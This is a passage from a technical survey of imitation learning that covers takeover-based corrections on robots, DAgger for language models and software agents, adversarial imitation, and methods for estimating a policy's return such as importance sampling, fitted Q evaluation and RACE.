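Robot-gated methods let the robot request help instead. *Physical AI* describes one such method, ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that such estimates can fluctuate during training and may not match the moments when a person would step in.

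### Takeovers on recent robots

Takeovers now help to refine large pretrained robot policies. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared them with ordinary demonstrations. Their robot had two hands with 20 joints each and performed short tasks with a marker pen. They started with 200 demonstrations per task, then added either 50 or 100 more demonstrations or the same number of corrections from takeovers. Across the four tasks that allowed takeovers, adding corrections led to higher success than adding demonstrations, whether they added 50 or 100.

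The hardest of these tasks was passing the marker from one hand to the other. Success rose from 10 percent to 65 percent after 50 corrections, but only to 70 percent after 100. Roughly 50 more would have brought it to about 75 percent. Each rate comes from 20 trials. Collecting 100 corrections took 3.9 working hours, compared with 2.0 for 100 demonstrations, so the advantage of corrections is smaller per hour than per episode.

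Taking over a robot hand is difficult because the hand jumps if the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's, and the recording then starts with a movement unrelated to the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore returned the robot to a pose from before the failure, let the operator match it, and blended the robot's and operator's commands over two seconds. They couldn't do this for a task in which one hand rotates a marker, because they had no way to return the marker to its earlier position between the fingers.

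Poorly chosen corrections may not help. *DexHiL* (2026) reports that, in grasping a plush toy with a robot hand, a DAgger variant succeeded 20 percent of the time and an offline baseline 35 percent. With 20 trials each, that difference could be due to chance. DexHiL's method, which collects a correction when failure is imminent and keeps the recovery that follows, reached 65 percent. On pulling out a tissue, the DAgger variant reached 80 percent, the offline baseline 75 percent and DexHiL's method 95 percent.

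It can also be useful to keep more than the corrections. For a robot folding a box and hanging up a jacket, *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compared training on takeovers alone with training on the whole corrected episode, including the parts where the policy acted. Average progress through the tasks was:

| Training data | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
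| Whole corrected episodes | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |

The initial policy had learned from human demonstrations, not robot ones, so some of the first jump may come from having robot data at all. Each round also got the robot further into the task, where the operator had new failures to correct.

As a policy improves, it should need less help. When *Recova* (2026) trained a robot to draw a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Mean success across all the paper's tasks rose from 23.8 to 77.5 percent. *RaC* (2025) reports that training on recoveries and corrections outperformed the best earlier method while using a tenth of the data collection time, on tasks such as hanging a shirt and sealing a container. The policies did better the more recovery movements they made, which suggests that they had learned to retry rather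 than to avoid every mistake.

### Learning a reward from the demonstrations

Sometimes the expert leaves after the demonstrations, but the learner can still practise in the environment. Adversarial imitation uses the demonstrations to build a reward for this practice. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, write the general problem as a contest between a policy and a reward function. With J_r(π) as the return of π under reward r, and C as a class of possible rewards, the learner solves

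minimise over π: max_{r∈C} [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π) ]

The inner maximum is the furthest the learner's return falls behind the expert's under any reward in C. If C contains the true reward, the true return gap can't exceed this maximum, so a policy that makes it small does nearly as well as the expert or better, even though nobody specified the reward.

GAIL, mentioned earlier as a possible remedy for causal confusion, gets its reward from a classifier. The learner runs some episodes, and GAIL trains the classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then makes the learner harder to tell from the expert, and the cycle repeats. In the toy drive, the classifier would soon give a low reward to the ditch, where the expert never goes. The learner would try both actions on the shoulder and find that one leads to the ditch and the other back to the lane.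 It would learn to steer back even though no demonstration shows how.

The gain in horizon dependence comes from comparing whole distributions of states and actions. Let D be the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of state-action pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ T · D

In the toy drive, D is 0.37, which gives a bound of 37 points, compared with a true gap of 36. Cloning controls only the error rate ε on the expert's states, and D can be as large as T · ε, which gives T²ε again. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding results for tasks without a fixed end, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is on the order of 100 for GAIL and 10,000 for cloning. As with DAgger, the two multipliers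 apply to different errors, so GAIL's bound is better only if its training brings the two distributions close together.

That training takes many interaction steps, because each new reward creates a new reinforcement learning problem. GAIL typically needs about 3 million steps on simulated walking robots, according to *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022). That is 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

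The adversarial objective is also closely related to cloning. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a version that adds a bonus for random actions, so that each reward has exactly one best policy. They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, solving the adversarial problem over a class of rewards is equivalent to cloning with the log loss over the best policies for those rewards. The equivalence also holds with finite data if the environment is deterministic.

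In this version, the advantage must therefore come from the smaller set of candidate policies. An ordinary network can copy the expert in the lane and do anything on the shoulder, but a policy that is nearly optimal for a reward such as "stay close to the lane centre" has to steer back. Working out which policies are optimal requires knowing how the car responds, which the learner finds out through interaction.

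### Gains that came from the test setup

Published comparisons have sometimes made cloning look worse than it is. ValueDice, an adversarial method that can also run without interaction, outperformed cloning on simulated walking robots even when both learned from only one expert episode. This was surprising because, in theory, no offline method can improve much on cloning in the worst case.

Li and colleagues found that the difference came mostly from overfitting. ValueDice performed poorly without its penalty, which kept the network from fitting the few demonstrations too closely. When they trained cloning with weight decay, a standard penalty against overfitting, it also came close to the expert's return. They proved that, in a simplified tabular case, cloning's solution is optimal for ValueDice's offline objective. Without interaction, neither method has any guidance in states the expert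 didn't visit.

A single episode is enough for cloning because these simulated robots always start in nearly the same position and respond to an action in the same way every time. A learner that copies the recorded actions closely therefore follows the recorded path and never reaches an unfamiliar state.

Earlier studies had hidden this by subsampling the demonstrations, for instance keeping only one step in 20. That removes most of the states the learner will pass through, which hurts cloning far more than methods that can interact with the environment. In the subsampled test, ValueDice failed even with interaction, but another adversarial method, DAC, still worked. So interaction can make up for missing data, but the size of its advantage on these benchmarks depends heavily on whether the researchers subsampled the demonstrations.

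### Language models that continue their own text

A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In ordinary training it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens of a human-written text, but in use it continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the handwriting recognition program had the same problem.

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions, increasingly often as training goes on. Sun and colleagues trace this gradual mixing back to DAgger. Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling keeps the next token of the original text as the target. Suppose the text is "She drove to Paris on Monday" and the model predicts "on" instead of "to". The next target is still "Paris", which teaches the model to write "She drove on Paris".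 An expert who saw "She drove on" would have suggested "Monday".

On-policy distillation supplies such an expert in the form of a stronger model, the teacher. The student writes a text, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student minimises

E_{s∼d_π, a∼π} [ log π(a | s) − log π*(a | s) ]

where π is the student, π* is the teacher and the state s is the text so far. This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the token receives a score of −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90 percent, the score is +0.6.

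Reverse KL penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but only slightly for leaving out things the teacher might write. In the earlier task with three equally good yellow blocks, a policy that always picks the same one has an infinite log loss but a reverse KL of only 1.1. Reverse KL therefore suits a small student that can't reproduce everything its teacher does. But it measures agreement with the teacher, not success at the task, so it may penalise a fatal mistake no more than a harmless one.

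Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, point out two practical limits. When the teacher is a commercial model, its probabilities are often unavailable. A weak student may also go wrong early in a long task, and the teacher's scoring of the rest of the attempt is then wasted.

### DAgger for software agents

In May 2026, Li and colleagues applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. In each turn, the agent searches files, edits code or runs a command, and then reads the result. As in standard DAgger, either the student or the teacher acts in each turn, the teacher's share of turns falls as training progresses, and the teacher labels every turn. Unlike on-policy distillation, the method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher's own turns also keep the early attempts from collapsing.

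The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. All the DAgger training used 2,338 tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in which a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning in this comparison is behavioral cloning of the teacher's successful attempts.

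| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, alternating turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beats on-policy distillation, the best baseline, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 more bugs fixed. Chance could explain much of either difference alone, but the gain is similar for both students. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that baseline trained on only 293 tasks. Both students are small models far from the frontier, and the results don't show how much DAgger would help a leading model.

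In the variant in the second-to-last row, the student makes the first turns and the teacher finishes the task. Li and colleagues call it AggreVaTe-style because AggreVaTe also has the teacher take over from the student partway through. But the variant doesn't estimate how any action affects the task's outcome, and it weights every label equally, so it doesn't test AggreVaTe's main idea.

Li and colleagues measured distribution shift in the fine-tuned student directly. They had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and computed its reverse KL from the teacher on the text the student produced. During supervised fine-tuning, the divergence first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued on more of the teacher's attempts, so further cloning moved the student away from its teacher in the situations the student reached. With DAgger, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and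 stayed there.

The following table extends a comparison by Li and colleagues to the other methods. The weight is how much each example counts in training.

| Method | Who produces the states | Which action the learner trains on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning, supervised fine-tuning | Expert | Expert's | Equal |
| DAgger | Learner, with some help from the expert | Expert's | Equal |
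| Human-gated DAgger | Learner until a takeover, then the expert | Expert's, during takeovers | Usually equal |
| AggreVaTe, AggreVaTeD | Learner | Any action tried | Return if the expert takes over afterwards |
| Adversarial imitation | Learner | Learner's own | Return under a learned reward |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner's own | Log of teacher's probability over learner's |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner's own | Return compared with the learner's average |

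## Estimating return directly

Every training method described so far leaves a developer with several candidate policies, or many checkpoints of one policy, and ranking them by imitation loss often gives the wrong order. The developer can instead estimate each one's return by running it on the real task, running it in a simulation, or working out from existing recordings how well it would have done.

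### How many rollouts a comparison takes

The simplest estimate of J(π) is the average return over n rollouts. If the rollouts start from the same distribution of states as real use, this estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated tests would equal the true return. A single test can be far off. For a task that either succeeds or fails, with true success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 20 rollouts and a true rate of 50 percent, that is about 22 percentage points either way.

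Comparing two policies takes more rollouts because both results are noisy. For an 80 percent chance of finding a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each policy needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |

At two minutes per rollout, the comparison in the top row takes about 26 hours of robot time.

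Small tests can therefore only show large differences. Kripner and Straka tested every policy on the same 25 moves with a real robot arm that moves chess pieces. With 128 real demonstrations, a policy that had first trained in simulation succeeded in 18 trials, while one without that training succeeded in 2. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. With 256 demonstrations, policies succeeded in 14 to 17 trials with simulation training and 5 to 10 without it, depending on the length of training. A difference between 14 and 10 could easily be chance.

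### Reweighting logged episodes

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from episodes that another policy recorded, here called the logging policy, b. One way is to give more weight to the episodes that the new policy, π, would produce more often. This is importance sampling. Let τ be a whole episode, G(τ) its total reward, and P_π(τ) and P_b(τ) its probability under each policy. Then

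J(π) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) · G(τ) = Σ_τ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · G(τ)

The last sum is an average over episodes that b produces, so we can estimate it by multiplying each logged return by the ratio in brackets and averaging. This ratio, the episode's weight, seems to require a model of the environment. But an episode's probability is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of the environment's responses and of the policy's actions. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, and everything else cancels:

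w(τ) = Π_{t=1…T} π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

*Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2021) lists the two standard assumptions: the logging policy must give some probability to every action π might take, and its choices must not have depended on information missing from the recorded state.

Even then, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Suppose there are two actions, which the logging policy chooses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and π with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio for a single decision is 1.125 or 0.5. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is

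0.8 · 1.125² + 0.2 · 0.5² = 1.0625

For an episode of T decisions, the average squared weight is this number raised to the power T, or about 1.8 for 10 decisions and 430 for 100. The variance of the weight is that average minus 1.

After 100 decisions, a typical logged episode contains the more common action 80 times and has a weight of 0.012. An episode that contains it 90 times has a weight of 39. More than half of π's own episodes would contain it at least 90 times, but only about 1 in 175 logged episodes does, so the estimate depends mostly on a few logged episodes. Even if every episode earned exactly 1 point, an estimate from 1,000 episodes would have a standard error of 0.65.

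Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two common improvements. The step-wise version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It has a bias that disappears as the data grow, but much less variance. Hanna and colleagues recommend estimating b from the log even when its true probabilities are known. If b chooses two actions with equal probability but they make up 60 and 40 percent of the log, using the estimated probabilities corrects for the imbalance.

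### What expert recordings leave out

In the toy drive, the cloned policy steers into the ditch after it drifts onto the shoulder, while the policy retrained with DAgger steers back. Importance sampling on the expert's drives gives both policies the same score:

| Policy | True return | Basic estimate | Step-wise | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 64 | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Retrained with DAgger | 100 | 37 | 63 | 100 |

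The expert never drifts, so the recordings don't show what either policy does on the shoulder. The step-wise estimate is close to the cloned policy's true return only because it counts everything after an unrecorded action as zero, and the return from the ditch happens to be close to zero. The weighted estimate is just the expert's own score.

According to *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026), robot datasets typically record observations and actions but not whether the task succeeded. They also rarely contain action probabilities, and a person operating a robot has none to record. The person may also have acted on something the cameras missed, like the driver who heard on the radio which road was blocked. When two policies choose exact steering angles without randomness, their angles almost never match, so nearly every weight is zero.

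### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, needs no action probabilities from the log. It learns Q(s, a), the expected later reward if the car takes action a in state s and the policy under evaluation, rather than the expert, then takes over. It works as follows:

1. Split the log into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'.
2. Start with a network that predicts zero everywhere.
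3. For each step, compute a target, y = r + Σ_{a'} π(a' | s') · Q(s', a'), using the network's current predictions. At the last decision of an episode, the target is just r.
4. Train the network to predict the targets from s and a, then compute new targets. Repeat until the predictions settle.
5. Average the predictions over the recorded starting states, with π choosing the action.

Each round of fitted Q evaluation (FQE) carries information about the final reward back one decision, without multiplying probability ratios as importance sampling does. In a simulated car-racing task, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) found FQE significantly more accurate than importance sampling.

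This approach introduces a bias that the data may not reveal. The target uses Q at the action that π would take in s', even if the log has no example of that action there. In that case the network extrapolates, and the next round of updates carries the extrapolated value back to earlier states. A network too simple to represent the true Q adds further errors.

The method fails completely when all the demonstrations are successful. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing the task and every recorded episode earns it, a network that predicts 1 for every state and action fits all the targets exactly, whichever policy we are evaluating. Every policy then gets an estimated success rate of 100 percent.

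Episodes that stop too early cause the opposite error. If the operator ends a recording while the robot is still attempting the task, the log looks the same as that of a failed attempt. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) explains that this makes value estimates systematically too low, particularly for policies that retry until they succeed.

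### Doubly robust estimates

The doubly robust estimator starts from a learned Q and uses importance sampling only to correct its errors. For a logged episode, it works backwards from the last decision:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + [π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)] · [r_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here Q̂ is the learned estimate, V̂(s) is its average over π's actions in state s, and D_{T+1} is zero. The estimated return is the average of D_1 over the log. The last bracket is the difference between what happened after the logged action and Q̂'s prediction.

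For one decision in the two-action example, suppose the more common action earns 10 points and the other earns nothing. The true value of π is 9. Suppose Q̂ is slightly wrong and predicts 9 points for the more common action and 1 point for the other.

| Estimate | Common action logged (80%) | Other action logged (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q̂ alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |
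| Importance sampling | 11.25 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Doubly robust | 9.325 | 7.7 | 9 | 0.65 |

The correction removes the bias of Q̂, and the estimate varies much less than with importance sampling because the weights multiply only small prediction errors. Jiang and Li prove that the estimator stays unbiased over any number of decisions if the action probabilities are correct and Q̂ comes from separate data. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to step-wise importance sampling. Even with a perfect Q̂, the variance can be large when the environment is random, because the weights then multiply differences due to chance.

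### How the estimators compare

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, using 10,000 rollouts to establish each policy's true return. They counted how often each estimator's error came within 10 percent of the lowest:

| Estimator | Near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which blends FQE with doubly robust estimates | 30.0% |
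| FQE | 23.7% |
| Step-wise weighted importance sampling | 4.7% |

No method was consistently best. Combining FQE with importance weights helped most when the learner's model was badly wrong or data were plentiful, but it could make the estimates worse when the environment was random or the researchers had to estimate the logging policy.

The difference between the two policies affected accuracy even more than episode length did. When episodes were short and the policies were similar, lengthening the episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate. On Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 decisions per episode, the methods that learn values directly were barely more accurate than averaging the logged returns, which ignores the new policy.

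Cloned policies should be among the easier ones to evaluate, because they stay close to the recorded behavior. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports this. FQE's ranking of cloned policies had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks, and its rankings were less accurate for policies that strayed further from the data. But offline reinforcement learning logs include rewards, unlike ordinary demonstrations. The standard estimators can also fail. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each of them had a negative rank correlation on at least one task.

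### Simulators and learned world models

A developer can run as many rollouts in a simulator as the available compute allows, but someone has to build the simulator first. For their chess simulator, Kripner and Straka had to reproduce the arm's motors, the measured position of the board, a scan of the king and the views of both cameras. Success in the simulator may also differ from success on the robot.

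A few real trials can correct for the difference between simulation and reality. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 percent of many simulated trials. The developer then repeats 50 of the starting positions on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 60 percent of them, compared with 72 percent in the matching simulated trials. The real success rate is 12 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58 percent. If the true rate is near 50 percent and simulation and reality agree in 90 percent of pairs, 40 real trials with this correction are about as informative as 100 real trials without the simulator. If they agree in only half of pairs, this simple correction gives a worse estimate than the real trials alone.

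A world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a network that generates the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. The policy chooses its actions from the generated images, and another model uses them to judge whether the task succeeded. But the world model generates each new stretch of video from its own previous output, so its errors can compound as a cloned policy's do.

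Deng and colleagues compared three world models with their own version of FQE, which uses a pretrained vision network and a learned success detector. In a simulated test called CALVIN, a policy had to complete up to five subtasks in a row. The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed at least that many:

| Estimate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator rollouts (true rate) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 82 | 76 |
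| FQE | 95 | 82 | 69 | 61 | 54 |
| Ctrl-World | 96 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | 98 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldGym | 75 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The world models' estimates were useless beyond the first subtask or two. FQE was more accurate, but its estimate for the full chain was 22 points too low, probably because the log contained few examples of later subtasks that began after the earlier ones had succeeded.

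The pattern was similar on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks. On the longest tasks, FQE's estimates were off by 5.6 percent of the true return, while the world models' estimates were off by 54 to 69 percent. Some of that gap may come from timing. The return there shrank by 1 percent for each step the robot took, so an evaluator that predicted every success, but 50 steps too late, would underestimate the return by about 40 percent.

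On a real robot arm that stacked blocks, the differences were smaller:

| Evaluator | Relative error | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 7.5% | 0.90 |
| Ctrl-World | 10.3% | 0.49 |
| WorldGym | 17.8% | 0.44 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | 24.5% | 0.68 |

The margins of error for FQE and Ctrl-World overlap. The test also involved only three policies, whose true success rates of 33, 58.5 and 81 percent make them much easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. FQE learned from 100 rollouts of another policy as well as 150 demonstrations, so the all-success problem did not arise. Its success detector was not trained on this task and was right 83 percent of the time.

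### Classifying actions as hopeless or not

To choose between policies, a developer needs only a score that rises and falls with return. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, built one for robots that pick objects out of a bin. They call an action feasible if a perfect policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if not. Let ε be the average probability per decision that a policy takes a catastrophic action when it has made no such mistake before, and c the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible action. Then the success rate is at least

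1 − T · (ε + c)

This bound resembles the cloning bounds, but harmless errors add nothing to ε, such as policy A's five small steering errors in the red-light example.

A failed episode doesn't show which action caused the failure, but every action in a successful episode must have been feasible. Irpan and colleagues therefore score a policy with SoftOPC, which is the average of the policy's own Q values over actions from successful episodes minus the average over all logged actions. A good Q function should give higher values to actions from successful episodes.

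SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success across 15 grasping models, compared with at most 0.50 for the three older measures tested. The models' real success rates ranged from 17 to 91 percent. The test used 4,000 recorded grasps, 40 percent of them successful.

SoftOPC requires a policy that chooses actions by their Q values, and an ordinary cloned policy has no Q values. It also requires some failed episodes in the log, because if every episode succeeds, the two averages are the same and every policy scores zero. Where researchers could use both methods, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that FQE ranked policies better than SoftOPC on nearly all tasks.

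### RACE: a score from successful demonstrations alone

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, return to the situation most developers of cloned policies are in, with successful demonstrations and no rewards. Their score compares predicted actions with held-out demonstrations, as the imitation loss does, but changes how the errors add up:

1. At each recorded observation, the policy predicts a chunk of actions. RACE measures its distance from the demonstrated chunk, separately for parts such as movement and rotation.
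2. It finds similar moments in the demonstrations and measures how much the demonstrated actions differ from one another there. This gives a threshold, η.
3. A distance δ up to the threshold scores 1. A larger one scores exp(1 − δ/η). The parts are then combined so that the lowest score matters most.
4. RACE multiplies these step scores together from the start of the demonstration, and averages the running product over all steps and demonstrations.

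In the red-light example, A's small steering errors would probably fall within the range of normal driving, so A would score 1. B matches the expert for 40 decisions and then makes a large error. If that step scores 0.1, the running product stays at 0.1 for the remaining 60 decisions, and B's score is 0.46. RACE therefore ranks A first, although B had the better error rate and log loss.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they added noise to a policy that puts the lid on a box. They added either slight noise throughout the task or strong noise while the policy aligned the lid. Both changed average prediction error by almost the same amount. The slight noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and RACE by 1 percent, while the strong noise lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and RACE by 53 percent.

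For the main simulated test, they trained policies on eight two-handed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's success in 200 rollouts. Using ten held-out demonstrations, the measures ranked the checkpoints as follows:

| Measure | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best checkpoint in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 95% |
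| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 75% |
| Action error (squared) | −0.22 | 0% | 20% |

Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 rollouts of two kinds of policy on real robot arms, across six tasks. For the diffusion policies, which they tested on three of the tasks, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in almost the reverse order of their success, while RACE's ranking followed success on all three. For π0.5, validation loss ranked the checkpoints moderately well, and RACE ranked them better.

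Other metrics did better than RACE on some tasks. On a simulated task of clearing objects into a drawer, validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.64 for RACE. The checkpoint that RACE ranked highest fell short of the best one by 17 percent of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, compared with 1 percent for validation loss. On a coffee-making task, plain action error did better than RACE.

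The score is sensitive to the threshold. A policy that exceeds the threshold by 2 percent at each of 100 decisions scores 0.43, lower than the score of the policy that ran the red light. In an ablation on four tasks, setting the threshold to the largest difference among similar demonstrations reduced the rank correlation from 0.76 to 0.31. The main results also use settings chosen for each task, and with one shared setting the average correlation across all the tests fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

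RACE also can't show what a policy does in states missing from the demonstrations. It would probably miss the robot arms in Cowling's study that never left their resting position, because the demonstrators also paused there. And it only ranks policies, so a developer who needs to know whether one succeeds 60 or 90 percent of the time still has to run it.

### Choosing a checkpoint on a fixed budget

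A score that takes little compute is therefore most useful for deciding which checkpoints to test with rollouts. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an off-policy evaluation measure that fits this use, called regret@k. It is the difference in return between the best policy overall and the best among the k policies that the score ranks highest. A score can have a low regret@5 even if it rarely ranks the best policy first.

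With ten or so checkpoints and a budget of 200 rollouts, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Lower the learning rate or average the weights before comparing checkpoints, and decide in advance what counts as success.
2. Rank all the checkpoints with RACE or another score that needs no rollouts, and keep the top five.
3. Run each of the five 20 times from the same starting positions. Alternate between the policies, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper affects them all equally.
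4. Run the best two another 25 times each, and choose the one with more successes overall.
5. Run the chosen policy 50 more times from new starting positions, and report only these results.

Concentrating the rollouts on two finalists makes the choice more reliable. If their true success rates are 50 and 60 percent, the better one comes out ahead about 74 percent of the time after 20 rollouts each and 83 percent after 45. Demonstrating the difference would take 385 rollouts, but choosing a finalist requires less evidence, and a wrong choice here lowers the success rate by only 10 percentage points.

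A developer who wants to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better should use a test designed for this. If two policies are equally good, checking an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stopping at the first positive result will find a difference far more than 5 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues point to sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking and can save many rollouts when the gap between the policies is large.

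The last 50 rollouts are necessary because the winner's earlier score is partly luck, as with the best checkpoints in Mandlekar and colleagues' study. If all the checkpoints have a true success rate of 50 percent, the best of five will score about 63 percent on average in 20 rollouts each, and the best of ten about 67 percent. New rollouts don't have this bias, though 50 of them still leave an interval of 14 points either way. They also test only one trained policy. To show that one training method is better than another, a developer has to repeat the training with several random seeds and test each resulting policy.

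## Training on return instead of imitation

A developer who can measure return can use it to train a policy, as well as to choose between trained policies. Training on return removes the mismatch between the training objective and task return that causes many of cloning's failures. But the learner then has to find good behavior itself, and someone has to write a reward that captures the task.

### The two gradients

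Cloning and reinforcement learning both change a network in small steps, and both build those steps from ∇log π(a | s), the direction in which to move the network's weights to make action a more likely in state s. With the log loss, cloning follows

E_{s∼d_π*, a∼π*} [ ∇log π(a | s) ]

Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, which is, up to a constant factor,

E_{s∼d_π, a∼π} [ A_π(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s) ]

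Here the advantage A_π(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π, minus its average return from s. The formula is the policy gradient from the first section in another form, because π · ∇log π equals ∇π. Subtracting the average return doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

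| | Cloning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the states | Expert | Learner |
| Who chooses the actions | Expert | Learner |
| Weight of each action | Always 1 | Advantage, which can be negative |

Suppose a car reaches a red light with 60 points still to earn. It keeps all 60 if it brakes and loses them if it runs the light. If it brakes in 10 percent of its drives, it averages 6 points from there, so braking has an advantage of 60 − 6 = 54 and running the light has an advantage of 0 − 6 = −6. A harmless steering error on the straight road has an advantage of 0. Cloning gives the expert's action a weight of 1 both at the light and on the straight road.

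Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the cloning gradient of a language model so that it resembles a policy gradient. For a prompt x with a recorded answer y*,

∇log π(y* | x) = E_{y∼π} [ (1/π(y | x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y | x) ]

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the model reproduces the recorded answer exactly and 0 otherwise. On average, supervised fine-tuning is therefore reinforcement learning with a reward for exact reproduction, multiplied by the inverse of the answer's probability. If the model would write the recorded answer once in 100 attempts, the multiplier is 100. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls fine-tuning a degenerate case of reinforcement learning.

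Wu and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that this multiplier makes training unstable if the recorded answer is unlikely. Fine-tuning reads the answer from the data, so it doesn't depend on the model sampling it. In a standard output layer, the gradient for the recorded token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it can't exceed 1. But the multiplier does affect where training concentrates. The gradient for a token with a probability of 1 percent is about ten times as large as for one with a probability of 90 percent.

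### Cloning successes raises a lower bound on return

Developers often fine-tune only on successful examples. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) build on older results in reinforcement learning to show that this maximises a lower bound on return.

Let b be the policy that produced the examples, and let R(τ) be 1 if episode τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. As in importance sampling,

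J(π) = Σ_τ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ)

Any positive number x satisfies x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio in brackets gives

J(π) ≥ J(b) · ( 1 + E_{τ∼D⁺} [ log P_π(τ) − log P_b(τ) ] )

where D⁺ is the distribution of successful episodes. Only log P_π(τ) depends on the learner, and its average over D⁺ is the log loss with the sign reversed, apart from terms for the environment that training can't change. Lowering the log loss on successes therefore raises a floor under the return.

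At the start, the learner equals b, so every ratio is 1 and the bound is exact. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the data, because each successful episode adds an error proportional to x − 1 − log x, where x is its ratio. This expression is 0.31 when the policy makes an episode twice as likely as b did, and 1.4 when it makes it a tenth as likely. It grows without limit as x approaches zero.

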